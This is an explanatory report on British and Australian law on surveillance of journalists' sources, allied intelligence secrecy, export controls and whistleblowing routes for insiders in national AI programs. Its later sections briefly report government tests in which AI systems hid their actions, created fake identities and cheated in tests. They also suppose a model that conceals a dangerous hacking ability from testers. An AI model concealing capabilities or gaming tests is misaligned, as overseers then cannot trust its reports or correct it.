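*Communications data* shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and often from where, but not what they said. Phone companies hold it, so investigators can obtain it without needing access to a journalist's phone or notebooks.

Suppose a newspaper reports the engineer's test result. Her employer's access log shows that eight people opened the file that month. Investigators obtain the reporter's phone records for the same month and compare the 400 numbers listed there with those of the eight people. Only the engineer's number matches, and the records show a twelve-minute call with her on the evening after she opened the file. The investigators now have a suspect without having read any messages or questioned the reporter. If the two had met without calling each other, location records might still have placed both phones in the same part of town.

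The Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted in its *OPEN Judgment* (2026) that an authority may need only communications data and what it already knows to identify a source. Using this data also exposes people who had nothing to do with the leak. In one police investigation in Northern Ireland, the call data contained more than 1,000 phone numbers, and officers identified the owners of 600, according to Computer Weekly's *McCullough Review finds PSNI failures but no ‘systemic’ surveillance of journalists*.

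### Who approves a request in Britain?

The main British law is the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Police who want communications data normally apply to officials working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. In national security cases, a senior officer of an intelligence agency can authorise the agency's own request.

Since February 2019, any request whose purpose is to identify or confirm a journalist's source has needed a second approval, from a *Judicial Commissioner* (a serving or retired senior judge). The commissioner must consider the public interest in protecting the source and whether another public interest overrides it. Investigators can skip this step only if there is an imminent threat to life.

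Police who seek a journalist's phone records do not have to notify her or her lawyers, and a phone company that tells her about the request without permission commits a crime. If the police wanted her notebooks instead, they would normally have to apply to a court and let her object.

The Act requires the extra approval only when the purpose of a request is to find a source. An earlier code of practice, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, made the same distinction. Under that code, police did not need a judge's approval to obtain the records of, for example, a journalist who was the victim of a crime or a suspect in one unrelated to her work. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on investigators recognising and admitting that they are looking for a source.

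Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the authorities need a warrant to listen to calls or read messages. A secretary of state issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner approves it, or reviews it within three working days if it is urgent. Applicants who want to identify a journalist's source must state that purpose in the application.

### Bulk interception

GCHQ can also intercept communications in bulk. A bulk warrant covers a large flow of traffic, such as the data in an undersea cable, and need not name a suspect. Computers filter the traffic with search terms, and analysts examine some of what remains. An analyst could therefore come across a journalist's source by chance.

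Campaign groups and journalists challenged an earlier version of this system after Edward Snowden revealed how it worked. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber in *Big Brother Watch* accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but held unanimously that the British rules had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Among other faults, the rules let analysts use search terms connected to a journalist without first getting approval from a judge or other independent body. Analysts also needed no such approval to keep storing and examining journalistic material they had found by accident.

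Parliament had by then replaced those rules with the 2016 Act, but an agency that retained confidential journalistic material obtained through bulk interception still only had to inform the Commissioner afterwards. The government later amended the Act by a remedial order, a procedure for correcting breaches of human rights. Analysts now normally need independent approval before they search intercepted content for a source or for confidential journalistic material.

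### The Northern Ireland cases

Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney made *No Stone Unturned*, a 2017 documentary about the 1994 murder of six men in a Loughinisland pub and police collusion with the group responsible. The film showed two unpublished documents from the Police Ombudsman's office, one of them marked "Secret". On 31 August 2018 police arrested both men on suspicion of theft and of breaching the Official Secrets Act 1989, and searched their homes and offices. A court later ruled the search warrants unlawful. The Police Service of Northern Ireland apologised and agreed to pay £875,000 to the two men and the film company, according to Press Gazette's *Police in Northern Ireland tried to identify journalists’ sources* (2025).

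The two journalists suspected that there had been other attempts to find their sources besides the searches. In June 2019 they complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears claims about covert surveillance and holds part of its proceedings in secret. Their case revealed several earlier operations, including some against Vincent Kearney, a former BBC correspondent. He and the BBC brought their own claim in 2024.

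| Date | What the authorities did | Who approved it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2009 | MI5 obtained Kearney's phone records | MI5 itself | MI5 admitted it in September 2025, during his case |
| 2012 | London's Metropolitan Police obtained McCaffrey's and Kearney's records | For McCaffrey, a detective superintendent | During McCaffrey and Birney's case |
| 2013 | The PSNI obtained ten pages of McCaffrey's outgoing calls | A detective superintendent | The same case |
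| 2018 | The PSNI authorised surveillance of a suspected source, to see whether he or she met either man | The Chief Constable | The same case |

The 2013 request was much like the engineer example. McCaffrey had asked the police press office about alleged payments to a senior official, and had twice delayed his story when the office asked him to. When he said he could not wait indefinitely, a detective applied for his call data to "identify a PSNI employee who has passed police information to a journalist", according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *OPEN judgment McCaffrey and Birney* (2024).

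In December 2024 the tribunal ruled that the operations of 2012, 2013 and 2018 were unlawful. It awarded each man £4,000 for the 2018 surveillance but nothing for the phone records, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Press Summary* (2024). It dismissed other complaints, including one about a request that Apple preserve data from Birney's account. It also decided that the lack of a judge's prior approval did not in itself make the operations unlawful under the Human Rights Act.

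The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on Kearney's case on 23 July 2026. In its 2006 applications, MI5 had not said that he was a journalist or that it wanted to find his sources. In its 2009 application, it said both, but argued only that it could not get the information efficiently in another way. MI5 conceded that it had breached his rights while acting in good faith. The tribunal went further and found the intrusions disproportionate as well as unlawful. It reached the same conclusion about the police forces, though it thought some of the PSNI's requests, made after the murder of a police officer, might have passed the correct test.

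MI5 and the PSNI must each pay Kearney £10,000. Computer Weekly's *MI5 and PSNI ordered to pay damages to BBC journalist Vincent Kearney* reports that this was the first time MI5 had been ordered to pay damages for unlawful surveillance. The money does not undo the harm to his work. The Irish Times' *‘They described me as a threat to national security’* (2026) reports that, after the revelations, sources told him he "might as well have been a tout", local slang for an informer.

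A third complainant, the journalist Christopher Moore, received only a statement that the tribunal had made no determination in his favour. This means the judges found nothing unlawful, but he cannot tell from it whether anyone watched him.

### What the McCullough review counted

After the 2024 judgment, the PSNI's Chief Constable, Jon Boutcher, faced questions about how common such operations were. He had already commissioned the barrister Angus McCullough to examine the force's records from January 2011 to November 2024. McCullough reported in September 2025, finding no "widespread or systemic" surveillance of journalists or lawyers.

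The police had made 378 requests for communications data relating to journalists, many of them about matters such as bomb warnings. McCullough identified 24 that seemed intended to find a source. Officers had approved 21 of these without recognising that the law required an overriding public interest. Amnesty International pointed out that this was more than double the number the force had given its oversight board. Boutcher replied that the mistakes should be seen against more than 110,000 authorisations, according to Police Professional's *McCullough Review identifies PSNI failures but no ‘widespread or systemic’ unlawful surveillance*.

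McCullough was more troubled by a practice called "washing through". Officers compared the numbers dialled from police phones with a list of journalists' numbers, many of which the journalists had given to the press office. In 2011 they checked more than 65,000 calls. The spreadsheet they used covered well over 1,000 people and organisations. The force last used the method in March 2023. McCullough thought it had been almost entirely ineffective at finding improper contacts.

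The same search of phone records could be more effective in a small, secret AI program, where few employees have any reason to call a reporter. If an engineer had used a work phone, managers would not need records from a phone company.

### David Miranda at Heathrow

Border powers let British police take a journalist's material without first asking a judge. In August 2013 David Miranda was changing planes at Heathrow while carrying encrypted files from the Snowden archive between two reporters. Police used Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to hold him for almost nine hours and take his devices. Schedule 7 lets officers question travellers, without suspecting them of anything, to find out whether they are involved in terrorism. Refusing to answer or hand over a password is a crime.

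Miranda lost in the High Court in 2014. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2016 that the stop was lawful, but declared Schedule 7 incompatible with Article 10 of the European Convention because no independent person had to check the seizure of journalistic material. In 2019 Parliament created a second border power, aimed at hostile acts by foreign states, and required officers to get a Judicial Commissioner's approval before using journalistic material.

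This kind of check comes after the police have taken the device. It may stop them from reading a reporter's files, but it doesn't get the files to her editor on time. The engineer would take a particular risk by carrying her evidence to a foreign publisher in person.

### Australia's secret warrants

Since 2015, Australian phone and internet companies have had to keep certain communications data for two years. The data includes the parties to a call, its time and length, and location data, but not the content or a person's web browsing history. Police and the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, can normally obtain the data with approval from one of their own officers.

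An Australian agency that wants a journalist's data to identify a source must first obtain a *journalist information warrant*. Police apply to a judge or another approved authority, and ASIO applies to the Attorney-General, a government minister. Whoever decides must be satisfied that the public interest in issuing the warrant outweighs the public interest in protecting the source.

In Australia, unlike in Britain, a *public interest advocate* has the job of arguing the case against a warrant. The advocate is a lawyer or former judge appointed by the prime minister. But the advocate cannot speak to the journalist, so may not know that the source feared for her safety or that the story exposed a danger to the public. Anyone who reveals that such a warrant exists, or that an agency has applied for one, can face two years in prison.

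The system failed within two years. In April 2017 Australia's federal police commissioner, Andrew Colvin, disclosed that officers investigating a leak had obtained a journalist's call records without a warrant. He said they had not understood the requirement. The police had not told the journalist about the breach. They destroyed the records, but Colvin accepted that the investigators could not forget what they had seen.

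The number of warrants can understate the number of intrusions, because police can use one warrant to authorise access to data many times. In 2017–18 the Australian Federal Police obtained two journalist information warrants and used them to authorise access 58 times. The public totals also exclude ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency.

### Compulsory help and compulsory answers

An encrypted app can hide the content of a conversation, but a law of 2018 lets Australian agencies seek help from the companies that make or run such products. It created three measures:

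- A *technical assistance request* asks a company to help voluntarily.
- A *technical assistance notice* orders a company to use an ability it already has, such as decrypting data for which it holds the key.
- A *technical capability notice* orders a company to build a new ability. The Attorney-General can issue one only with the communications minister's approval.

Agencies still need a warrant to read messages. They cannot make a company introduce a "systemic weakness" that would endanger other users, but they could ask for help with one person's phone. An employee who reveals a notice without permission risks up to five years in prison.

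ASIO can also use *compulsory questioning warrants* to question people who have never been charged, and refusing to answer is a crime. The warrants began as a temporary measure in 2003, and in 2020 Parliament extended them beyond terrorism to espionage and foreign interference. On 20 August 2026 the Senate passed a bill that made the powers permanent, according to The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026).

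These powers do not target ordinary leaks to newspapers, but Australia's espionage offences are broad enough to cover some publications. If ASIO treated the engineer's disclosure as suspected espionage, it could try to question the reporter, who would have to choose between naming her and risking prison.

### Is independent approval enough?

When Boutcher apologised to Kearney in July 2026, he said much had changed since the unlawful requests. He cited independent approval of requests for communications data and extra scrutiny by Judicial Commissioners, as 4ni's *PSNI Chief Issues Sincere Apology To Journalist After IPT Judgment* (2026) reported.

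Some evidence supports him. Nearly all the unlawful requests for phone records date from before March 2015, when British police were first told, in a new code of practice, to ask a court for data that would identify a source. McCullough found that none of the PSNI's requests to identify a source succeeded after that. The 2024 annual report by IPCO, the Commissioner's office, also reports good compliance across the 600 public bodies it oversees.

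But investigators who cannot get phone records can use other powers. In August 2018 a request for McCaffrey's and Birney's call data stalled after a colleague pointed out that it concerned journalists. Eight days later the Chief Constable approved surveillance of their suspected source. Such surveillance comes under an older Act, so the rule about Judicial Commissioners does not apply.

The value of a judge's approval also depends on the information the judge receives. The judge who approved the searches of the two men's homes and offices that month had heard only from the police. The court that overturned the warrants said the hearing "fell woefully short of the standard required" for fairness. A Judicial Commissioner who considers a request for phone records does not hear from the journalist either.

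Requiring approval also does not help when nobody asks for it, as the Australian case of 2017 showed. Someone then has to discover the breach, and the British inspectors missed some. The PSNI did not tell them until 2025 about the 2018 surveillance or about a 2023 operation to monitor a journalist's public social media posts. In the second case, the inspectors had specifically asked about operations involving journalistic material, according to Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists*. IPCO replied that it does not depend on voluntary disclosure, because inspectors also examine samples of files, but this sampling does not seem to have uncovered either operation.

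MI5's record gives further reason for caution. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *OPEN JUDGMENT*, after hearings in July 2022, concerned MI5's failure to follow the legal safeguards for stored personal data for a considerable time. In a separate case about an MI5 agent, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner said his office and the courts had been misled, and that such failings "undermine the entire basis of oversight" (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*).

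A journalist who discovers a breach may still find it hard to enforce her rights. The PSNI's late disclosure disrupted two hearings in McCaffrey and Birney's case. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the tribunal could not make the force pay the wasted costs, although five tribunal judges had said it needed that power (The Detail, *Journalists subject to unlawful surveillance denied legal costs*, 2026). According to Prospect, the tribunal decided 99 percent of more than 4,000 cases for the state. That figure does not prove bias, since many people who complain can only guess that someone watched them.

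Independent approval has therefore made one method of finding sources harder to abuse, at least in Northern Ireland. The engineer cannot rely on this protection, because a Judicial Commissioner might well decide that protecting a secret AI program overrides protecting a source, and she would not know that anyone had asked for approval. Kearney waited almost twenty years to learn what MI5 had done in 2006, and he found out only because two other journalists had complained.

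## How do secrets shared among allies limit disclosure?

Under *originator control*, also called the third party rule, a government that receives secret information from an ally may not release it without the ally's consent. British and Australian officials could therefore know of a danger in an American AI program and still need US permission to announce it. But sharing a secret also increases the number of people who can leak it, and some famous leaks reached the public through an ally.

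### Five Eyes and the third party rule

The closest intelligence partnership is the *Five Eyes*, made up of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of Anglo-American codebreaking in the Second World War. The US and the UK signed the founding agreement, now called UKUSA, in March 1946, and the other three countries joined over the following decade. The agreement was still the basis of their cooperation when the agencies released early versions of it, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reports that the two original signatories promised not to tell any third party about the pact, and that GCHQ acknowledged it only in 2006.

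The five countries share by default all the signals intelligence they gather, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The campaign group sued for records and obtained a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, a rare example of how governments word originator control. Each side promises not to disclose the other's information "to a third Government without the prior consent" of the supplier, and to use it only for the purpose given. The agreement also covers private contractors, whose staff may handle an ally's secrets.

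The literal wording does not stop Britain from informing its own parliament, which is not a third government. But as Privacy International points out, governments have interpreted the rule to cover oversight bodies. A separate promise to protect the information roughly as strictly as the supplier does would rule out publication in any case.

Suppose an American agency tests an AI model for a program it shares with Britain and finds a serious danger. The warning could stall as follows:

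1. The agency classifies its report and sends it to British officials for use in the joint program only.
2. A British regulator hears of the report only if Washington agrees, or if British officials decide that the regulator is not a third party.
3. The regulator wants to warn the public, so the British ministry asks Washington for consent. Washington refuses or does not reply.
4. A parliamentary committee asks for the report. Under British law, ministers can withhold an ally's information from the Intelligence and Security Committee if the ally does not consent and national security requires secrecy. If the committee has already seen it, the prime minister can make the committee leave it out of its published report.
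5. Someone asks a court to order publication. The judge must consider the government's evidence that the ally would share less in future.

An official who published the report anyway could face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The regulator's best option may be to repeat the test independently, because the result would not belong to the US government. But it would need access to the model, and a joint program's terms might give both governments control over all results.

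Germany's parliament met this obstacle after the Snowden leaks, when a committee investigating cooperation with the NSA asked for lists of the search terms the Americans had supplied. In 2016 the Constitutional Court let the government refuse. In 2020 the same court held that originator control, an ally's power to decide who sees the intelligence it supplies, must not prevent independent oversight of foreign surveillance. It expected the government to negotiate terms with its partners that allow such oversight. In Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, the oversight body does not count as a third party, according to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. The body can therefore read shared secrets, but this does not let it publish them.

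The rule also lets a state try to prevent misuse of its information, and share warnings it would otherwise have kept to itself. These are better justifications than sparing officials embarrassment. In one case of misuse, Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, and the Americans sent him to Syria, where he was tortured.

### The seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

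The main British case on originator control concerned Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain. Pakistani authorities arrested him in 2002, and an MI5 officer questioned him in Pakistan. He said that the Americans then flew him to Morocco and that interrogators tortured him there. By 2008 he was in Guantánamo Bay, facing an American military trial. His lawyers asked the High Court in London to make the Foreign Secretary hand over documents that might show Mohamed had confessed because he was tortured.

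In August 2008 the judges found that he was entitled to the documents. At the government's request, they left seven short paragraphs out of the published judgment. These summarised what American officials had told MI5 about his treatment. His lawyers later got the documents through the American courts, so the remaining dispute in London was whether the public could read the seven paragraphs.

David Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, said that publication would breach originator control and that the United States had threatened to reconsider how much intelligence it shared with Britain. The judges thought the paragraphs identified no agents or secret methods, but in February 2009 they kept the paragraphs secret because of the threat. They reopened the question after further argument, including from news organisations, and ordered publication that October. Miliband appealed.

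On 10 February 2010 all three appeal judges ruled that the paragraphs should be published, according to the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application) v Secretary of State* (2010). By then a federal judge in Washington, ruling in another prisoner's case, had accepted Mohamed's account of his torture. The Foreign Office immediately published the paragraphs, which recorded sleep deprivation and threats to make him "disappear", as quoted in Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010).

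The ruling confirms that a British court can override originator control, but it is a weak precedent for disclosing information that is still secret. Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010) reports that the government said it accepted the decision "in the light of disclosures in the US court". Miliband told MPs that he would have won without those disclosures. The case for releasing an unpublished AI test result would have no similar US ruling to support it.

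It is hard to tell how much harm publication did. Global Issues reported that American officials played down the damage at the time. Two years later Kenneth Clarke, the minister responsible for the planned reform, wrote in a UK Government document that "some of our allies" had begun to restrict intelligence exchanges. Neither account is neutral, because the Americans wanted to reassure an ally and Clarke wanted Parliament to change the law.

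### Closed courts since 2013

Mohamed and other former prisoners also sued the British government for damages. The government settled in 2010, saying it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The next year the Supreme Court held, in *Al Rawi v Security Service*, that judges could not hear secret evidence in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013), which created the *closed material procedure* for civil cases in the higher courts:

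1. A minister or another party asks the judge to allow the procedure. The judge may agree if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if the procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The government asks to withhold particular documents. The judge considers this without the other side or its lawyers.
3. If disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the document, however strong the public interest in it. The judge also considers ordering a harmless summary.
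4. A special advocate, as in the Afghan case, represents the excluded side, but normally cannot discuss the secret material with them after reading it.
5. The judge decides the case on all the evidence and can keep part of the judgment secret.

Ministers argued that the alternative to secret hearings in such cases was "no justice at all", according to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). They had a point, because under the older rules a court that accepted a claim of secrecy excluded the document altogether, and not even the judge could rely on it. If the engineer sued over a hidden test, a judge could now read the result and rule on it, but the public might still learn nothing about the danger.

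The Law Gazette reported in 2024 that 25 special advocates, the lawyers on whom the procedure depends, had refused new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system.

Section 17 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013* goes further by preventing courts from making the kind of order Mohamed used, which required the government to hand over sensitive information to help someone bring or defend a case over a third party's wrongdoing. The ban covers intelligence material automatically, and ministers can extend it to other material by certifying that disclosure would harm national security or international relations. A person can ask a court to review a certificate, but government lawyers told the independent reviewer that nobody had. Neither section 17 nor the closed material procedure applies to criminal trials, so prosecutors could not use them to convict the engineer on evidence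 hidden from her.

Mohamed also sued a Boeing subsidiary in the United States for allegedly helping to arrange the flights. In 2010 an appeal court dismissed the case because hearing it could expose state secrets.

### AUKUS and its AI work

AUKUS is a defence pact that Australia, the UK and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first part will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other advanced military technology, including AI and autonomy. In April 2023 the three countries tested a swarm of AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles in England. They retrained the AI models in flight and swapped models between countries. They have also worked on shared software that helps patrol aircraft process sonar data.

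A model that all three countries trained may not have a single originator. If each country can veto the release of a test result, only results that the most secretive partner agrees to release can be published.

Civilian cooperation is more open. In September 2025 the UK and the United States signed a non-binding technology agreement that included joint work between their government AI testing bodies, though the United States reportedly suspended it that December over trade disputes. An international network of such bodies, including those of Australia, France, Japan, the UK and the United States, has published joint test results. In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains whose signatories include Australia, Israel, Japan, the UK and, since February 2026, India. The declaration commits them to protecting sensitive technology, but it is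 not a secrecy law. None of these arrangements would by itself make the engineer's disclosure a crime. Tests that companies allow under their own agreements with these bodies raise separate questions.

### Can sharing AI research break export law?

On 1 May 2024 the three AUKUS governments each set out how they would exempt the others from export permits, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024). The resulting licence-free zone opened that September and covers most controlled military and dual-use items. In return, Australia tightened its rules for other countries, partly to match American controls, as Gilbert + Tobin's *DTCA a new AUKUS normal* explains.

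The controls apply to technology on Australia's Defence and Strategic Goods List. Part 1 of the list covers military items and Part 2 covers dual-use ones. The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2012) contains all but the last of these offences:

| Provision | Conduct without the required permission | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 | Supplying listed technology from Australia to someone abroad | 10 years |
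| Section 10A (new) | Supplying it within Australia to a foreign person | 10 years |
| Section 10B (new) | Passing on military or sensitive dual-use items abroad after they left Australia | 10 years |
| Section 10C (new) | Helping or training foreigners abroad with listed military items | 10 years |
| Section 14A | Publishing listed military technology | 10 years |
| Sections 14B and 14C | Publishing any listed technology in breach of an official notice | 10 years |
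| Defence Act, Part IXAA (new) | Certain work for, or military training of, a foreign military or government | 20 years |

The last row comes from a separate 2024 law, passed after reports that China was recruiting former Western military pilots. The law exempts work for the other Five Eyes governments. A former Defence Department engineer might need permission to join a French or Japanese government AI agency, but would not need it to join an American one.

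"Supply" includes emailing plans or giving someone access to a file. Section 10A applies to some people born abroad but exempts those from approved countries, including France, Germany and Japan, and those who hold a recognised Five Eyes security clearance, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Can I supply DSGL technology to a non-exempt foreign person within Australia* (2024). The approved-country exemption works only inside Australia. If the engineer's file contained listed technology, emailing it to a newspaper in Paris could break section 10, while emailing it to an American reporter in New York might not, though both emails could still break the secrecy laws.

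Most academic AI research should be safe. The list covers particular military and dual-use items, not AI as a subject, and the Act exempts information from *fundamental research*. To qualify, the research must meet two conditions:

- Researchers intend to publish the results, or would ordinarily share them broadly.
- Nobody has restricted disclosure for the security or defence of Australia "or any foreign country".

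A university team that plans to publish a paper on how models deceive their users would normally pass. Research inside a national AI program would fail the second condition, and a US government restriction would be enough to remove the Australian exemption. The exemption also does not cover software, so a researcher could publish a paper freely but need a permit to send its code to a colleague abroad, if the code is on the list. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as software.

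The publishing offences, which predate AUKUS, are the greatest concern for journalists. If a minister reasonably believes that publishing some listed technology would prejudice security, defence or international relations, the minister can forbid a person to publish it for up to 12 months. The head of the department can impose an interim ban of up to 90 days. Both bans are prior restraints imposed without a judge, and the journalists' defence in the Criminal Code does not apply. A story reporting that officials had hidden a failed test would probably contain no listed technology, but one that reproduced the technical report might.

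American and British export rules also exempt published information and certain basic research. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, except for published weights. In May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### More secrecy, or more sources?

When allies share secrets, strict secrecy duties spread in two ways. Allies ask for them, as when Australia changed its export law to enter the licence-free zone. Secrecy laws also give an ally's information special protection, as the Australian and British leak offences do. Under section 6 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a newspaper can even commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure of defence information that Britain gave another state in confidence and that then leaked from that state.

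Yet sharing secrets has also repeatedly led to their disclosure. Katharine Gun exposed an American request while working for a British agency, and Edward Snowden exposed British programs while working for an American one. In 1996 the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager revealed much about Echelon, a Five Eyes system for searching intercepted messages, with help from intelligence staff in his country, the smallest of the five. A London court released the paragraphs about Mohamed's treatment after an American judge had published similar facts.

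Sharing a secret more widely also makes a source harder to find. Investigators can question everyone in a day if eight people in one office opened a test report, but if sixty people in three countries opened it, investigators need help from foreign agencies and have many more phone records to compare. The engineer could also choose a publisher in whichever country protects the press best, which would often be the United States.

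Someone who leaks shared secrets would not escape prosecution by living in an allied country. American prosecutors charged Julian Assange, an Australian, for conduct outside the United States, and allies have extradition treaties. The leaker's own country could also prosecute. Governments that learn from past leaks may also share AI test results with only a few officials in each capital, which would remove much of the benefit of sharing them.

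Originator control therefore seems to make official warnings harder and leaks easier, which is bad for safety. A regulator could explain a danger without the details that would help an attacker, but someone leaking in a hurry might include them. Privacy International suggests writing an exception into sharing agreements so that oversight bodies in both countries can review the information. For AI, governments could add to these agreements a deadline for the originator to approve a public safety warning that omits technical details. They would find this easier to agree on before a test goes wrong than afterwards.

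## Where could someone inside a national AI program lawfully report a danger?

In Britain, Australia and the European Union, an insider can usually report a danger to someone with the right clearance or to someone who understands advanced AI, but rarely to someone with both the clearance and the expertise. Few official routes end with the public learning of the danger. The insider's choices depend first on whether secrecy law covers the finding, and it probably does not cover findings from much of today's government AI testing.

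### What governments test and what they publish

The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known government testing body outside the United States. It belongs to the government's science department rather than to an intelligence agency. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wider release, according to Eastern Eye. Microsoft, Google and xAI have also agreed to hand over models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Companies take part voluntarily. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

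The AI Security Institute publishes a fair amount, including some alarming results. In July 2026 it posted an article on models that cheat in tests, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, can hack. Eastern Eye describes the institute's tests in which AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being told to.

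But the institute chooses what to release. It withholds companies' confidential information, as well as details that could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass the tests. The detailed terms on which companies give it access to their models do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company can delay or veto a report.

Defence programs publish much less. The British Ministry of Defence has released its rules for developing and testing military AI, but it does not normally release test results for particular weapons. In 2024 France set up a military AI agency, which now has a supercomputer for classified work. That same year, Australia ordered a top secret cloud from Amazon for its defence and intelligence agencies. The public knows that these computers exist, but not which models run on them. By contrast, Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol funded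 by the British government, is used mostly for open research.

Some bodies do both open and classified work. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research brings universities together with GCHQ. In France, the secretariat that helps the prime minister set the classification rules also steers the national institute for testing AI. A researcher at either could be free to publish some findings but face prison for disclosing others.

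### When is an AI finding an official secret?

Suppose a test shows that a commercial model can break into the software that controls a power grid and that the model hides this ability from testers. The Official Secrets Act 1989 does not mention AI, and whether it covers the finding depends largely on who the test was for.

| Person | Only employment or contract rules apply if | The 1989 Act applies if |
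|---|---|---|
| Official at the institute | The institute ran the test for its own research, and the finding would not help anyone commit a crime | The test supported an intelligence agency, concerned military equipment or used another government's confidential material |
| Contractor whom the institute pays to run tests | The same | The same |
| Employee of the company that built the model | She knows the result from the company's own commercial work | She works on a government contract that involves a protected subject, an official gave her protected information in confidence, or a minister has placed her under section 1(1) |

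Support for an intelligence agency is the easiest of these conditions to meet by accident. The Act defines security and intelligence to include work "in support of" the agencies and any information they hold. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ. If the institute ran the power grid test to help the centre, the result would count as intelligence information, even though civilians produced it and anyone can buy the model. An official who leaked it would commit an offence if the leak was likely to damage the agencies' work. If the institute had run the same test for a public report, the official might only have broken the Civil Service Code, for which she could lose her job. Publishing the method of attack could be a crime in both cases, because it would help others commit crimes.

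Defence information is easier to recognise. A test of a chatbot inside a targeting system probably qualifies, but a flaw in the same chatbot does not qualify merely because soldiers use chatbots.

The company employee's position is the least certain. She is a government contractor if lending a model to the institute counts as providing a service to the government, but no court appears to have decided whether it does.

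If she is not a contractor, she has more freedom than the other two. The Employment Rights Act 1996 lets workers report a danger to anyone's health or safety, and a confidentiality clause cannot prevent a protected report. She may go to the press if she reasonably believes the information is true, is not seeking personal gain, and acts reasonably. Normally, she must also have already told her employer, or fear retaliation or a cover-up. An official with the same finding might have no such protection, because disclosing it could be a crime.

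### When security limits reach a private laboratory

An employee of a private company may not know which of these positions she is in, because governments can restrict research informally. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to the article, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause that work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. The private conversations had been going on since the summer. Two days after the article appeared, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

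VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". There are good reasons to keep a method of breaking encryption secret, and VandeHei thought the government had acted sensibly. But the public didn't know that officials had stopped any models, so it could not judge whether they had stopped the right ones.

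A request to pause does not in itself make any information classified. An employee who revealed only that her company had received such a request might therefore face dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prosecution, unless officials had shared classified information with her.

A British minister could impose secrecy rather than request it. The section 1(1) notices described earlier are not limited to civil servants and contractors, so a company's cryptography researchers could receive them if they were working with GCHQ. Even a harmless disclosure about that work could then be a crime.

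### The British routes

An insider who wants to stay within the law in Britain has these main options, besides her own managers:

| Route | Who may use it | Clearance and AI expertise | What the recipient can compel | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff counsellor | Staff of the intelligence agencies | Clearance; no known AI expertise | Nothing by law, though the agencies promise access to documents | No; the counsellor reports to ministers |
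| Civil Service Commission | Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies | No AI expertise; access to secrets only by arrangement | Information from departments | Only in general terms |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Anyone, about the use of surveillance powers | Clearance; a panel of technical advisers | Documents and access to systems | Through an annual report, from which the prime minister can remove passages |
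| Intelligence and Security Committee | Nobody as of right; the committee chooses its witnesses | Access to secrets; no known AI specialists | Information from the agencies, unless a minister refuses | Through reports with the secrets removed |
| AI Security Institute | Anyone, but only informally | Strong AI expertise; clearance for some staff | Nothing | Only if the institute decides to publish |

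Intelligence staff have the weakest legal position. The whistleblower protections in the 1996 Act exclude staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and members of the armed forces. A GCHQ engineer whose managers punished her for reporting a dangerous test could not bring the whistleblowing claim that a bank clerk could. She could see the staff counsellor, as Katharine Gun could have done, but the government does not appear to publish regular figures on how many people do. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust the counsellor or whether any warning has changed a decision.

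The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a better choice if the danger involves surveillance. People can lawfully give him information for his work despite a duty of secrecy, and his inspectors can examine an agency's systems. An engineer could tell him, for example, that GCHQ had trained a model on intercepted messages without authority. But his remit probably wouldn't cover a model that had merely learned to deceive its operators.

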